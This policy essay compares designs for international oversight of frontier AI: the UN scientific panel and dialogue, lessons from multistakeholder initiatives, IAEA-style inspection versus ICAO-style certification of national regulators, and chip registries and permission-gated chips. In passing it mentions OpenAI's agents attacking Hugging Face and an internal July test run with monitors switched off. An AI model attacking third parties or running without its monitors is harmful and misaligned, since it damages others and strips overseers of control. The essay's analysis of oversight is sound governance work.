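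Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said at a separate UN summit in Geneva that week that getting agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that she had also told governments and companies not to wait for a global framework before protecting children. The next session of the dialogue is in May 2027. A forum that meets once a year can't respond to an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents began four days after the first session ended.

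The scientific panel has a narrower job and may do it better. The UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve as individuals rather than on behalf of governments or companies. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel wrote its first report in three months and warned that safeguards weren't keeping up with AI's abilities and that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act.

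The panel helps gather information and, to a lesser extent, judge it. But it works mainly from existing research and can't demand a company's logs or unreleased models. It also lacks support from the United States, the country with the most frontier companies. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February, only the United States and Paraguay voted against them.

UN bodies don't always include every group with a stake in AI. The ITU, a UN agency, launched a commission in Geneva in July. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and China's ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. Critics wrote an open letter arguing that governments and companies shouldn't shape AI governance alone (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed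 it, said that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear about AI's harms.

The ITU's technical groups do more detailed work, and Chinese organisations are especially active in them. A state-backed Chinese academy leads an effort to build a testing system around an ITU standard for measuring AI models. The ITU can't impose such standards, but they can influence what buyers and regulators regard as safe. An American company that stays away from these groups lets its competitors write the tests that foreign customers may later ask it to pass.

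### Evidence from other industries

Companies and campaigners have run similar schemes since the 1990s for products such as timber, palm oil, clothing and minerals. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of a Harvard law clinic, studied them for ten years. Its *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 international initiatives with more than 10,000 participating companies. The researchers interviewed hundreds of people, analysed over 1,500 pages of rules and observed meetings. For some questions they compared only some of the initiatives, such as the ten oldest and ten newest.

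MSI Integrity concluded that the multistakeholder initiatives it studied were useful for learning and building trust, but had failed to hold companies accountable or protect people from abuse. Only 13 percent had representatives of affected people, such as farm workers, on their governing bodies. Most didn't require any unannounced inspections, and almost a third had no way for victims to complain. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect.

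Companies could protect their interests without a majority on the board. *The New Regulators* (2017), a survey of 45 initiatives by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, found that civil society was the largest group on 42 percent of governing bodies. But reforms usually needed the companies' support, and companies could delay them until campaigners ran out of time or money. A company could also leave if it didn't want to fix an abuse. One in five initiatives had no power to suspend, expel or otherwise penalise a member.

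The 2017 survey relied on what initiatives published about themselves. Neither study compared similar companies inside and outside an initiative, so the abuses might have been worse without the initiatives. Only one of the 40 initiatives in the 2020 review was in the technology industry, but the AI summits and the UN dialogue share the weaknesses it describes, especially the reliance on companies' goodwill.

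Bennett Freeman, who helped to found several of these initiatives, thinks MSI Integrity judged them against an aim they never had. In *Rethinking MSIs*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, he argues that they were meant to supplement governments that couldn't or wouldn't act, and that it is hard to prove that an abuse didn't happen. He accepts that many need better transparency and more members from poorer countries. He and MSI Integrity agree that a voluntary forum shouldn't replace regulation, which is the point that matters most for AI.

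### Shared facts and legitimacy

Multistakeholder forums can still provide an account of the facts that rivals can accept, which other overseers find hard to supply. Beijing has good reason to distrust a classified American benchmark, and outsiders have good reason to distrust a company's report on its own risks. Both have less reason to distrust 40 scientists from every region who publish their reasoning.

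Shared facts are most useful when someone has the power to act on them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires regular reviews by expert panels. Governments used these reviews to tighten the limits several times over the following decade. The UN's AI panel has no treaty to inform, but national regulators could use its findings when they update their tests and thresholds.

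Multistakeholder forums also contribute legitimacy, which gives people a reason to accept decisions they dislike. Guterres said in Shanghai in July that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Frontier AI affects people in countries that have no frontier company, little influence in Washington or Beijing and no place in the EU's institutions. The UN dialogue is one of the few places where their governments can publicly question the companies and the great powers.

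A government or charity benefits less from a place in a forum if it can't afford to participate fully. Organisers could pay for poorer participants' travel and technical advisers, publish the minutes of private meetings with companies, and explain in writing why they accepted or rejected major changes to a text. The Commission could have done all of this for the Code without giving anyone a veto.

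At the UN dialogue's session in New York in May 2027, governments could also ask the scientific panel to propose definitions and tests for the capability thresholds in the Call for Control. Companies and campaigners could then challenge the proposals in public before any regulator adopted them.

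## An international agency that checks national regulators

Governments could adopt the same tests for frontier AI and still apply them differently. If one country's regulator approves every model its companies submit, careful companies elsewhere may lose business to careless ones, and other governments may relax their rules to compete. An international agency could check whether each country enforces a common standard.

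The usual models for an international AI agency are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites. ICAO leaves the oversight of airlines to national regulators and audits those regulators.

### Inspecting sites or auditing regulators

The IAEA, founded in 1957, audits countries' nuclear material. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors visit those places, measure the material and compare it with the records, while cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved it between visits. They aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. When the agency finds a serious breach, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

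An international agency that checks national AI regulators would send inspectors into data centres and perhaps into the companies themselves. The inspectors could catch a breach that a national regulator had overlooked or hidden. But they would also see how the leading companies train their models, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) says that some of these secret methods would probably leak.

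The Security Council would be a bigger obstacle. The IAEA's compulsory inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty apply only to countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI agency would most need to inspect the United States and China, and either could veto a resolution against itself.

Trager and colleagues prefer jurisdictional certification, a system modeled on aviation regulation. A new International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies, and members would restrict trade with countries that failed certification.

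| | Nuclear model | Aviation model |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the agency checks | Sites and companies | National regulators |
| Who sees a company's secrets | International inspectors | Inspectors from its own government |
| Penalty for failure | Referral to the Security Council | Loss of trade with other members |
| What the agency could miss | Sites that nobody has declared | A regulator that looks competent but protects its companies |

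### One training run from licence to trade penalty

Suppose a company in a certified country wants to train a new frontier model. Under jurisdictional certification, the process could run as follows.

1. The company gets a developer's licence by showing that its systems are secure and that it followed the rules with earlier models.
2. It uses a licensed data centre. The operator must account for every advanced chip it buys, turn away unlicensed developers and report frontier training runs.
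3. Before training begins, the company tells its national regulator which data, methods and hardware it will use. The company or a third party assesses the risks, and the regulator checks that the run takes place on the hardware named.
4. When the model is ready, the regulator sets conditions for its use, including protection against theft and limits on who can modify it.
5. International auditors examine the regulator. They check that the country has put the common standards into law and that the regulator can enforce them.
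6. If the regulator fails, the country loses its certificate. Other members can then refuse to import its AI, or goods that companies elsewhere made with it, and can stop selling it advanced chips.

A careful developer could therefore lose its foreign customers because its regulator had been lax with another developer. That is harsh, but it gives developers a reason to lobby for a competent regulator.

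Trade penalties often fail because each government hopes others will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries should have to write the penalties into their own law to get a certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to agree among themselves to avoid it. But if one of a few large markets withdrew, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

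Small countries may not be able to afford a specialist regulator. The agency could monitor companies for these countries, and their governments would impose any punishment.

National regulators would keep most company secrets, but the agency's standards could reveal some. Suppose a developer finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. The agency should cut a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, but rivals would learn from the change that the discovery exists. To protect such secrets, the agency could sometimes accept a government's recommendation without a technical explanation, though other members would have less reason to trust the recommendation.

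Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, updated the plan in a *Foreign Affairs* essay on 3 December 2026. He suggests that the standards could ban the deployment of models that pose severe biological risks, require outside safety evaluations and allow AI to improve itself only under strict supervision. Auditors could easily check whether a country had adopted such rules, because its laws are public.

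The agency could not find every failure of oversight by reading national laws. In July an auditor could have noticed that California's SB 53 exempted the kind of test OpenAI was running, but could not have learned from any statute that the company had left its monitors off. Trager would also have the agency collect data from the companies that supply computing power and get leading developers to share information directly. The agency would need both to judge whether a regulator was doing its job.

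### The record of aviation audits

ICAO reports how well each country meets its standards, but it can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Other governments decide what to do about its findings. In early 2015 its auditors found serious faults in Thailand's aviation regulator. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the FAA, the US regulator, downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore the rating until 2025.

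ICAO also helps countries that fail its checks. After it found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. An AI agency would need to do the same, because many governments have never tested a frontier model.

Pressure like this works well on a country that depends on foreign visitors, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the leading country's regulator made a mistake. Most governments had relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and ICAO's audits had not revealed that the FAA was missing crucial information. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, European regulators on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Countries that buy American or Chinese AI would similarly need some testers of their own, even if the American and Chinese regulators had international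 certificates.

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding convention, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better aircraft, radar and pilot training explain much of the decline, so the figures don't show how much the audits contributed.

Trager and colleagues also draw on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses how well countries combat money laundering. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a grey list, or on a black list in the worst cases. Banks then check transactions with those countries more closely or stop doing business there. The share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. An AI agency could likewise persuade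 many countries to pass good laws without making models much safer. FATF tries to avoid this problem by also judging whether a country's system achieves 11 practical outcomes.

### Iraq and North Korea

The IAEA's worst failure came from checking only what a government had declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors who regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha found the declared material in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They discovered that Iraq had secretly been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, at undeclared sites and in parts of Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had not examined.

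The agency then began to use information from national intelligence services. To protect the services' sources, it let only a few staff see the information, made them sign non-disclosure agreements and punished leaks. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, but each country can decide whether to accept it.

An AI agency could make the same mistake by inspecting known data centres while a government trained a model elsewhere. It would need satellite images, electricity records and whistleblowers as well as official declarations.

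The inspectors did find the problem in North Korea, where their samples in 1992 suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The government refused them access to two suspect sites and threatened to leave the treaty, then froze its programme under a 1994 deal with the United States. When that deal broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of the country's first nuclear test.

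The IAEA had obtained the information and judged it correctly but could not force a change, so better inspection would not have solved this. The treaty also allows members to withdraw with three months' notice, so a country can use its membership to build expertise and then leave. An AI agreement would need a penalty that took effect quickly when a country left.

### Belfield's four institutions

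Control over chips could provide such a penalty. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions that would reinforce one another.

The first is national regulation based on computing power. Developers would start by notifying the government of large training runs. As the risks grew, they would have to submit a risk assessment and perhaps get approval before training. Regulators could eventually block the release of a model that failed its tests.

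An International AI Agency would then align and monitor these national systems. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the peaceful use of the technology, to give poorer countries a reason to join. It would begin with public documents and remote checks. Later, its inspectors might visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. They wouldn't need to see what the chips were computing.

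The penalty would come from a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Chipmakers could eventually add a component that requires a chip to receive regular electronic permission to keep working. If a country expelled the inspectors, the agency's members could withhold permission, and chips already in the country would slow down or stop.

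Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models in a joint project. Belfield compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries share the costs and the work. The F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending. He ranks a joint project above private and purely national projects on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. It would also create a conflict of interest, because the governments running the agency would own the most important project it had to inspect.

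The plan depends on chip supply being concentrated in a few companies. According to Belfield, many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each item on the list of export-controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip. An agency could start a useful registry with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Countries can't rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

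Random checks could detect a large diversion. Suppose the registry lists 3 million chips and someone secretly moves 1 percent of them. Those 30,000 chips would be about enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If auditors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the auditors have about a 95 percent chance of discovering that chips are missing. But this works only if the registry is complete, and the auditors would still have to find the missing chips.

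A complete registry has become harder to achieve since Belfield wrote in September 2024, because Chinese developers are turning to Chinese chips. Five of his six companies are American and the other is Taiwanese, so their reports would miss much of China's new supply. Even in 2024, he expected the agency to consist of US allies without China, which would have left out the main rival developers.

### How AI differs from uranium and aircraft

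Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium by checking how much is left, but this doesn't work for a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Running the stolen model also takes far less computing power than training it did.

Belfield answers that training is still a physical process that needs expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. An agency could therefore check a model before and during training, when it is easiest to control. This is a good reply for future models, but not for open-weight models already in circulation. Belfield also accepts that it would be weaker if training needed much less computing power.

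AI also changes faster than nuclear inspection rules usually have. The IAEA took more than a decade after its founding to agree on its standard inspection terms, and it took six years to widen them after the discoveries in Iraq. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might be dangerous. An agency can move faster when it doesn't have to amend a treaty. FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

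The third difference is that private companies hold the most capable models, whereas governments ran the first nuclear programmes. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that this makes finance a better guide than arms control, because banks also compete across borders and can spread risks that no single institution can contain.

A bank that breaks FATF's rules can quickly lose the foreign partners it needs to move dollars. Trade penalties would put less pressure on an AI company that kept its best model for its own research, so they are better suited to products on the market than to internal tests like OpenAI's in July.

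### What Støre, Stubb and Guterres have proposed

The leaders who want an international institution haven't chosen between these designs. Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the September Call for Control with Alexander Stubb, compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews. In a Politico interview reported by the Romanian news site DCNews, Stubb said he personally preferred an IAEA-like agency within the UN. But he wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN would run it. Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take it up, because those groups are more focused than the UN.

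The Call addresses UN members but doesn't say that the institution must belong to the UN, although Hindustan Times described it as a UN body. Nor does the Call say whether inspectors could enter companies, or what would happen to a country that failed an inspection. More than 30 countries now back the Call, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, which favours aviation as a model. Other governments made rival proposals at the General Assembly in September, including global principles from Britain and a UN convention from Türkiye.

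António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported exploring an institution when the Call appeared (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). In Barbados on 23 November he went further, asking governments to set up a multilateral framework by next year to manage AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He said companies had to be accountable too, as they are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. But he didn't specify who would do the checking or what powers they would have.

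Guterres won't be in office to meet his own deadline, because he is stepping down after a decade (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). One candidate to replace him has called for AI regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Diplomats can discuss the subject at an informal meeting of the General Assembly on 15 December, which Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes as preparation for next May's Global Dialogue.

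The agency doesn't legally have to be part of the UN. ICAO is a UN agency, but the G7 created FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Trager and colleagues also consider an independent nonprofit, like the one that coordinates internet domain names, and a partnership between governments and private organisations. A UN body would have more legitimacy in poorer countries and would suit China, which wants the UN to have a central role. But the US government opposes global control of AI, and negotiations among 193 countries would be slow. The best compromise may be an independent agency that any country can join and that reports publicly to the General Assembly every year.

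In July China and 28 other countries founded a rival organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tech Policy Press's *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. If China's group and a Western agency each certified their own members by different standards, a certificate would lose much of its value.

### Getting countries to consent

No agency can inspect or audit a country that refuses to take part. The first plan for the international control of atomic energy failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should give something up first. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. It would punish violations, and no country could use a veto to protect itself from punishment. The United States would give up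 its atomic bombs once the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. That December, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Washington and Beijing could reach a similar deadlock. The United States might demand inspections before selling China more advanced chips, while China might demand the chips before admitting inspectors. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) argues that governments associate AI with survival and military advantage, and will not hold back if they can't confirm that a rival is doing the same. Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the search for a single global AI institution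 was already fading by March 2024, partly because of geopolitics.

Supporters reply that an agency can start with willing countries. FATF started with 16 members and now has 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Fifty-two governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in little over a month in 1944, and ICAO managed without the Soviet Union until it joined in 1970. A modest start may be necessary, since campaigners of the time failed to put aviation itself under international control, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on the history of technology and international law.

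Trager thinks that an AI agency could be running within months and that the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. This seems optimistic about the United States, given President Trump's hostility to the idea. Without the two countries, the agency would mostly certify governments that have no frontier developer to regulate, and it would have little reach over the most important companies. It could still train auditors, set common standards and give members a shared basis for refusing unsafe products.

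A crisis might change what the great powers will accept. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986. By September, governments had agreed on a convention that requires countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and the Soviet Union signed it. Governments took until 1994 to agree on a broader convention on nuclear plant safety, which relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties.

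A disaster would probably make leaders more willing to agree to an international AI agency, but it would leave them little time to work out the details. Governments that want such an agency could draft its standards, audit procedures and trade penalties now.
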